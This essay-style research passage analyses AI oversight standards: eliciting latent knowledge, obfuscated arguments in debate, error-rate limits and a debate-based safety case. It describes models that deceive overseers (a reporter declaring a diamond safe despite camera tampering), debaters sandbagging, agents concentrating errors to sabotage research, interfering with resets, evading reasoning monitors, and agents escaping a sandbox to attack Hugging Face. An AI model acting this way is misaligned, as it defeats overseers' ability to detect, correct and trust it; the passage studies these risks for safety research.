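Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, add a worst-case requirement. They want a training strategy that gets a model to report what it knows, however training shapes the model internally. They look for one through a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" tries to describe a case where the trained model gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. The case has to be possible, but not likely. If the breaker finds one, the builder has to propose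 another strategy.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

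The builder first proposes training the reporter on videos that people can judge with confidence, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about the others. The breaker replies with this case:

1. The predictor has a detailed model of causes and effects in the vault, including events that the camera doesn't show. People have a simpler model.
2. Training could produce either a direct translator, reading the diamond's location from the predictor's model, or a human simulator, judging only by the video.
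3. People are right about every training video, so both reporters get the same score.
4. The system later finds a way to tamper with the camera that no person could detect. The predictor's model has to include the tampering in order to forecast the picture, but the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

This one case defeats the proposal. The builder can't reply that training would probably have produced the direct translator, because the requirement rules out relying on luck.

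In a later round, the builder uses debate or amplification to train AI assistants that help people understand the vault better. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods work as well as anyone could hope, and still find a counterexample in which a network learns facts about the vault with much less computation than the assistants need to discover and explain them. Similarly, a future AlphaFold might take far less computation to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The researchers want an honest system to need only slightly more computation to train than an ordinary one, so the budget could run out before people understand everything the predictor does. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget allows would then do perfectly in training but fail later. Debate therefore fails the worst-case requirement even if obfuscated arguments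 never occur.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved more generally that no training strategy that gives feedback only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. The developers can check its answers about the measurements, but they can't check whether its answer about sunshine is its own best guess or just the answer they would find convincing.

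This theorem seems to cover ordinary debate, because the judge rewards debaters only for what they write. It does not rule out strategies that also depend on a system's internal computations. Christiano and colleagues had already considered several, including one that penalises the reporter for using a lot of computation, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work while a human simulator has to reason through the video again. They found a counterexample to the simple version but couldn't rule out that a better version would work.

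### How an obfuscated argument violates the standard

The earlier argument for the false statement F has 1,024 leaves, one of them false. Both debaters know that F is false, so the model has already found the correct answer. Under the 2020 goal, the mechanism should therefore favour that answer with a manageable amount of effort.

Suppose the judge starts out undecided, and expects every leaf to be true if F is true and exactly one to be false if F is false. If she checks 20 leaves at random and finds no mistake, her confidence in F rises from 50% to 50.5%. She has moved slightly towards the wrong answer, although both debaters know the right one. To become reliable she would have to check most of the leaves, and the mechanism would no longer save her much work. If the debater split the claims 30 times instead of ten, there would be more than a billion leaves.

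Debate also fails Christiano's definition here. The debaters are almost certain that F is false, while the judge thinks it is about as likely to be true as false. A third party who knew both views, and how the debaters had reached theirs, would side with the debaters.

The judge could still meet the standard without finding the false leaf, for example if a probe revealed what the debaters believe.

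Falling back on direct judgement doesn't guarantee that the standard is met. Suppose the judge ignores the obfuscated arguments and gets 70% of the questions right on her own, as the fallback claim allows. If the debaters know all the answers, she still violates the standard on the other 30%. Rejecting every suspicious argument isn't enough to meet it either, because the mechanism should also favour a true claim when the debaters know it is true. Prover-estimator debate meets only part of the standard, because its guarantee for honest debaters covers only stable arguments.

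### Whether anyone can say what a model knows

The standard depends on the word "knows", which is hard to define. In his post on universality, Christiano says he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", and gives only examples of reasonable ways to ascribe beliefs. A commenter objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs alone unless they already know how rational it is. Otherwise, whoever interprets the outputs is deciding what the agent believes. Christiano answers this sort of worry by saying that he doesn't need to choose one interpretation, because a universal overseer has to be better informed under all the reasonable ones.

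Christiano and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by considering only clear cases. The breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. The best evidence that a model knows about an event is that it correctly predicts the event's visible effects while denying that the event happened. In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano says that eliciting knowledge only in such straightforward cases would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely.

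This is a good answer for obfuscated arguments. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater can prove that the number is composite, so a judge who remains undecided has failed to learn something the debater knows. We can see this without a theory of knowledge. The answer is less convincing when a debater only vaguely suspects that an argument is wrong.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes that a model can have tacit knowledge of a fact if it contains a representation of the fact that helps cause its behaviour. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge in a way that researchers can measure. A model has hidden knowledge if some method of scoring answers from its internal states ranks them more accurately than any external method. In tests on three language models, internal scoring revealed more knowledge than external scoring, with an average relative gap of 40%.

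Researchers could assess an oversight method by how much of this gap it closes. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with competition mathematics allows a rough comparison. With debate, their model's accuracy came within three percentage points of what it reached when trained on the real answers, so debate seems to have brought out most of what the model could do. But the experiment didn't separately test obfuscated arguments, where the gap should be largest.

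Another approach is to give a model a secret and test whether an overseer can discover it, as Cywiński and colleagues did. According to Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a fair test needs a model that withholds only what its overseer couldn't find alone, keeps withholding it under pressure, and still has the knowledge. If a few simple prompts reveal the secret, a method's success on that model proves very little.

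In a test of debate, the secret could be that a particular conclusion is false, and the debater's task could be to defend it with an obfuscated argument. None of the studies discussed here has tried this. Even a good result would leave some doubt, because the standard matters most on questions whose answers the researchers don't know.

### Whether safety requires this much

Barnes told Filan that learning everything a model knows would be sufficient, but that it's "a bit less clear whether it's actually necessary". She hoped it wasn't, though she thought it would be scary if a model knew a lot that it wasn't telling people.

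Suppose a system submits 1,000 proposals, 100 of which are bad, and recognises 60 of the bad ones. Five of those 60 would cause a catastrophe and the other 55 would waste some money. If the overseer learns only about the five, she violates the standard 55 times but stops every catastrophe the system foresaw. A developer might reasonably be satisfied with that.

Christiano and colleagues also limit their demand to correct answers to plain questions that people already understand, such as whether the camera shows what is really in the room. A model that knows viruses cause flu doesn't have to explain viruses to people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes it. They think correct answers to the plain questions may be enough, because people who stay safe can work out the harder ones later.

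A developer could go further and require the overseer to learn only about serious dangers, but the developer would then have to decide in advance which of the system's knowledge the overseer can safely miss. In the example, we know that the other 55 proposals only waste money, but an overseer who never hears about a problem can't judge how serious it is.

The worst-case requirement is harder to defend as a condition for using a method. It could rule out a strategy that would work on every network anyone ever trains, because the strategy fails on one that is merely possible. Christiano and colleagues reply that a strategy that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They can also test an idea much faster on paper than in an experiment. Even so, Christiano gave only about a 50% chance that any strategy could meet the requirement.

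These are good reasons to use the requirement in research, where a counterexample shows people what to look for in experiments. But a developer deciding whether to use debate needs to know how likely it is to fail, and a counterexample only shows that it can. Friedl and colleagues' theorem also shows that every method that relies on feedback about behaviour fails the requirement, so the requirement can't separate the good ones from the bad.

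Debate's failure to meet the 2020 goal is more serious, because it doesn't depend on an imaginary network. Barnes had already run into this failure in the debate about the two pipes. A developer who drops the worst-case requirement still has to deal with it.

### Errors that no model recognises

In the example of 1,000 proposals, suppose the overseer learns about all 60 bad proposals that the system recognises. She has fully met the standard, but she may still approve the other 40 bad ones because nobody knows anything is wrong with them.

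Barnes and Christiano could reply that they never set out to prevent incompetence. A system that doesn't know about an error also can't choose it for its power to mislead the overseer, so ordinary testing should catch such errors more easily. This is partly right, but training can favour errors that people miss even if the system never notices them. A research agent that earns more reward for surprising results may learn to search through hundreds of subpopulations without representing this as a mistake. The overseer could then know everything the agent knows and still be misled.

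The standard is also easier to meet when the system knows less. If the system recognised none of the 100 bad proposals, an overseer who learned nothing from it would fully meet the standard even if they approved all of them. A developer therefore also needs a limit on how many bad proposals get through, whether or not any model knows that they are bad.

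## A standard based on error rates and stakes

Developers can also set a maximum rate of harmful errors for a particular setting and treat oversight as adequate if errors stay below it. For example, a company might require that fewer than one in 1,000 of the research results it approves contain a serious error, provided that it uses the results only internally and tests them before building on them. An error counts even if no model knew about it, and the limit stays the same however many errors another method would have missed.

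### From one approval to a hundred

An error rate that sounds low may still be too high, because developers rely on many approvals at once. If each approval is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* approvals are all sound is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

| Error rate | 10 approvals all sound | 100 all sound | 1,000 all sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 5% | practically never |
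| 1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the example of 1,000 proposals, about 3% of the approvals were bad after debate with direct judgement as a fallback, compared with 4.5% after direct judgement alone. Debate therefore raises the chance that 100 approvals are all sound from about 1% to about 5%. It is clearly the better method, but a developer who needs all 100 approvals to be sound will still almost certainly get at least one bad one.

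Whether three bad approvals in 100 are acceptable to the developer depends on the setting. They may be if each one wastes only a week of somebody's time. But if the 100 approvals are steps in a single argument that a new training process is safe, one error may be enough to make the conclusion false.

### When errors aren't independent

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a judge has the same blind spots in every case. In a batch of 100 approvals with an average error rate of 3%, independent errors would leave the batch free of errors only 5% of the time, but there would practically never be 20 or more. If the errors were fully dependent, the judge would be right about the whole batch 97% of the time and wrong about all of it the other 3%. Dependence therefore lowers the risk of disaster when a single error is enough to cause one, but raises it when many errors are needed.

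The choice of cases used to measure the error rate matters most when an adversary chooses the cases the judge will face. Suppose a judge can be fooled by only one kind of argument, which turns up in 0.1% of ordinary cases. Tests on ordinary cases will show an error rate of at most 0.1%, but a system that has learned about the weakness can use that kind of argument every time and make the judge wrong every time. Obfuscated arguments could be such a weakness, since they may be rare in ordinary work but easy to construct on purpose, as the physics debates suggested. Training that rewards whatever gets past the judge will favour these arguments even if the system isn't plotting anything.

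### A safety case for debate

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They combine claims about the system's behaviour with claims about its setting, and engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what one might look like for an AI system trained by debate. All four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one of them, Irving, is the lead author of the original debate proposal.

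They imagine a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. After about 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The developers have to defend four claims:

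1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best.
2. When they play that well, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Developers need what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees to show that the debaters are playing close to their best. Training can only reward strategies that a model tries, so a debater could protect its existing habits by never trying a strong counterargument. Training would then level off even though much better play was possible. One proposed test is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get robust guarantees, and they call this a major gap. Debaters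 may also fall short without holding anything back, as Guan and Hou's small models did when they failed to learn prover-estimator debate.

The claim about correct answers rests on a comparison with an exhaustive process, impractical to run, in which judges examine every path through the tree of arguments. The developers have to show that a debate gives nearly the same answers as this process would, and that those answers are mostly true. An obfuscated argument makes the debate and the exhaustive process give different answers. Judges who checked all 1,024 leaves under F would find the false one and reject F, while a single debate would almost always miss it.

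Buhl and colleagues list "no obfuscated arguments" among the assumptions that their safety case needs. Showing that amplification also suffers from obfuscated arguments does not help establish that assumption. It would only mean that a safety case for amplification is incomplete for the same reason.

The premise has better support now than when Buhl and colleagues wrote. Prover-estimator debate was then unpublished, and they only believed it would avoid the problem. The theorems of 2025 and 2026 show that suitable debaters can stop a dishonest opponent from gaining by obfuscation, although developers still have to train such debaters. Honest debaters are not guaranteed to win if their arguments are too sensitive to small errors. Buhl and colleagues expected the protocol to return no answer in such cases, which would make it less useful but not less safe.

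The exhaustive process is also only as accurate as the human judgements at its leaves. Random errors should average out during training, but shared biases won't. Developers have to show that people's systematic errors are limited, and that the model standing in for human judges imitates them accurately. They can test people on mathematics, where the answers are known, but the results may not carry over to other subjects, and it is hard to say how much bias is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most difficult parts of the case. They also point out that a debater can use a word in different senses in different branches, much as OpenAI's debaters did with "the iceberg". Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which catches this.

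### Correcting the agent while it works

An agent may behave differently once the company starts using it, either because the questions it gets change or because it behaved well only to get through training. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training it. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers regularly update the model on the results.

Judging an oversight method by its error rate makes sense only in a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. In 2021, Christiano defined this as a setting where the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between updates, is small compared with the total value at stake. If a bad decision costs at most £10,000 and the developers update the model after every 100 decisions, they can lose at most £1 million before the next update.

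Further training can't correct errors that the debates fail to catch. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, that grows in proportion to

*rk*√*T* + *r*ε′*T*

Here *r* is the most harm one decision can do, *k* is the number of decisions between updates, *T* is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the share of errors that remains even when both debaters play well. The part with the square root comes from correcting the agent late, and the rest comes from errors that nobody catches. With *r* set to 1, *k* to 10 and ε′ to 1%, and ignoring constant factors, the two parts are:

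| Decisions | Loss from late correction | Loss from uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million |

As the agent learns, late correction causes less loss per decision, but uncaught errors keep accumulating at the same rate. The agent is rewarded when an obfuscated argument wins its debate, so more training of the same kind won't help.

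### How much harm the remaining errors can do

Because the developers can't tell which errors remain, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses each one as harmfully as possible. They also assume that sabotaging a paper takes some minimum number of bad actions, *Z*, and ask whether the agent could take that many in one run.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and it takes *Z* = 50 bad actions to sabotage a run. If errors are independent, there will be about ten per run and practically never 50. But an agent that could choose when to err might concentrate its errors in a few runs. Over 100 runs, a 1% rate allows 1,000 bad actions, which is enough to sabotage 20 runs if the agent makes no errors in the other 80. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run, not just on average over many runs. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate, however, is an average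 over many questions.

Errors could also build up across runs, reaching about 50 after five runs. Resetting the datacentre should prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating because their reasoning is similar.

Buhl and colleagues don't believe that anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind yet. Even a developer who was 90% sure of each of the four claims, and thought them independent, would be only 66% sure that all four were true. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the case with others that could fail for different reasons, such as arguments based on a model's internals.

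### Decisions that can't be undone

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and an AI system that has escaped human control may prevent people from correcting it. In high-stakes settings like these, online training is no protection, even if the agent can make only a few errors, because the first error may be a disaster.

When decisions are irreversible and could be catastrophic, the error rate has to be extremely low. If a company faces ten such decisions and will accept a one in 10,000 chance that any of them goes catastrophically wrong, the error rate per decision can be at most about one in 100,000. None of the debate experiments discussed here achieved an error rate anywhere near that low.

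Buhl and colleagues have two tentative ideas for such settings. Developers could have the agent propose many candidate actions and debate them before carrying any out, so that errors can be corrected before they cause harm. People may also make fewer mistakes when judging the most serious errors, in which case the errors they miss would be mostly harmless. An adversarial system would try to make people miss the serious errors instead, so developers would need good evidence before relying on this second idea.

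The more immediate hope is that some very important work is low-stakes. Early AI systems, working under careful restrictions, might do the alignment research that later and more dangerous systems will require. Whether this research is low-stakes depends on how people use the results. A wrong paper does little harm if researchers test its conclusions before anyone acts on them, but it may do a great deal if the company uses it to decide how to train its next model.

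For this reason, Buhl and colleagues propose that the developers debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If a single debate misses 10% of bad papers, three independent debates miss 0.1%. But if all three miss the same 10%, the extra debates catch no more bad papers than the first. A flaw that nobody can find in one debate will probably be just as hard to find in the next.

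### Methods that reveal their failures

A developer can manage with a much less accurate method if its failures can be detected. Suppose a method gives wrong answers to 10% of questions, but a signal flags most of the wrong answers and never flags a right one. The developer then uses only the unflagged answers. If the signal catches 70% of the wrong answers, about 3.2% of the unflagged answers are wrong, and the chance that 100 of them are all right is only about 4%. If it catches 99%, the error rate falls to 0.11% and that chance rises to nearly 90%.

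This requirement is weaker because it allows the method to fail often, and to fail on the very questions where people most want help. It still isn't easy to meet. The signal has to work on cases that a capable system has selected for their power to mislead, and it mustn't share the judge's blind spots. It must also leave enough answers unflagged to be useful, since a signal that flagged everything would keep out every error but leave people with no answers to use.

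Debate used to give developers no warning of obfuscated arguments. The average payoff in prover-estimator debate now provides a general warning, and Li and colleagues' sensitivity test flags individual arguments, though it also flags many true ones.

Another possible signal is a debater's own reasoning. A debater who defends F while knowing that it is false might say so in the reasoning she writes before her speech, and a monitor could pick this up without anyone finding the false leaf. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if it states an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. But training might teach models to leave such statements out. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Developers who followed this advice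 in debate could use the reasoning to decide whether to trust a verdict, but not to reward the debaters.

### Limits in developers' own rules

Many AI developers already say they will keep risk below some limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts twelve company policies meant to keep the risks of advanced models "at an acceptable level". METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

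Most of the thresholds in OpenAI's rules concern what a model can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. The company concentrates on risks that meet five criteria. One is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", which is close to the distinction between low and high stakes. Another is that the risk is "net new", so even this framework is partly comparative.

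Once a model crosses a threshold, the limit on risk is a matter of judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for a Critical capability it must also do this during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is no more specific, since it uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Such wording commits a company to having a limit, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a 3% error rate would be too high.

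OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* links the company's risk assessments to Californian and European law. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to ask for fuller arguments after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex, unexpected behaviour.

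The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After a team writes its safety case, someone else looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should be ready to pause all the affected runs. A run should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

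This procedure is itself a kind of debate, with people on both sides and senior staff as judges. It has a similar weakness, because a dissenter may be unable to find the flaw in a long safety case. But a reviewer with a veto can stop the run without finding the flaw, because the case is too long or too fragile to trust. OpenAI has thus decided in advance that if people still disagree, any one reviewer's doubts are enough to stop the run.

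The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model, as The Indian Express points out. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to public release. It also wrote that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on restricting what models could reach and trained its frontier models without live internet access. This resembles Buhl and colleagues' approach of controlling the setting when nobody can vouch for the system.

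OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the proposal builds on an essay by Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. This would require the whole industry to make failures recognisable, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of a model's misbehaviour a monitor would have to catch.

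### Whether a limit is any use if nobody can check it

One objection to all such standards is that an error limit gives no guidance if nobody can tell whether a method meets it. Testing for small error rates does take a lot of work. A developer who checks *N* independent cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. If each case were one of Buhl and colleagues' research questions, and experts had to redo the work to check it, the checks would take 15,000 to 45,000 days of labour, or roughly 65 to 200 years for one person. Testing against a limit of 0.01% would take ten times as long.

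Measuring error rates is difficult as well as expensive. Experts may be unable to check answers to the hardest questions, and errors that developers plant may be easier to catch than those a capable system makes itself.

Outside assessors can help with some of this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask the assessors to leave confidential evidence out of their published reports, though not merely because a finding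 is unfavourable, and the assessors may explain how omissions affect their conclusions. Their work is a useful check on a safety case, but it won't produce an error rate for arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

The comparative defence has the same difficulty, because showing that debate makes no more errors than direct judgement on obfuscated questions requires counting the errors of both. Although a comparison is easier to state than a limit, since it doesn't require specifying a number, it isn't much easier to check.

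A limit can also guide developers when they don't know whether a method meets it. If they can't show that debate is accurate enough for an irreversible decision, they have a reason not to let debate settle that decision. They can also change the setting in which they use debate, which is often easier to inspect than an error rate. An engineer can check whether a datacentre has an outside connection, how often the developers update a model, and whether anyone tests a result before using it. Such precautions can fail too, as OpenAI learned when its agents got out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, but people can test the precautions by deliberately trying to break them.

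So the objection is right about very small error rates on questions that nobody can check. There, a numerical limit mostly shows developers that they lack the evidence to go ahead. The objection is much weaker in low-stakes settings, where the limit can be looser and later experience reveals at least some of the errors.

### How formal a guarantee has to be

A developer could try to avoid measuring error rates by proving that a system is safe. How realistic this is depends on what the proof has to cover. Proving that a program never opens a network connection is a fairly modest goal, and proving that a large piece of software meets its entire written specification is harder. The most ambitious goal would be to prove that an AI system won't seriously harm anyone, which would require a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world and a precise definition of harm.

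Shah's doubts about formal guarantees concerned the ambitious end of this range. His critic wasn't much more optimistic, and called terms such as "provably safe" unhelpful overstatements. The critic thought a guarantee that a system won't directly cause a catastrophe would be empty, but valued attempts to write a safety specification, expecting them to show that the problem is very hard and that nobody is close to solving it. Shah replied that, in that case, such work clarifies problems but doesn't show how to build safe systems.

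Shah is probably right that developers can't wait for the strictest guarantees, at least if they intend to build such systems soon. This doesn't count against limits on error rates, which don't require a mathematical definition of harm, only that people can recognise a harmful error when they are shown one. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic similarly considers it "probably infeasible" to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It still wants a safety case to be a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.
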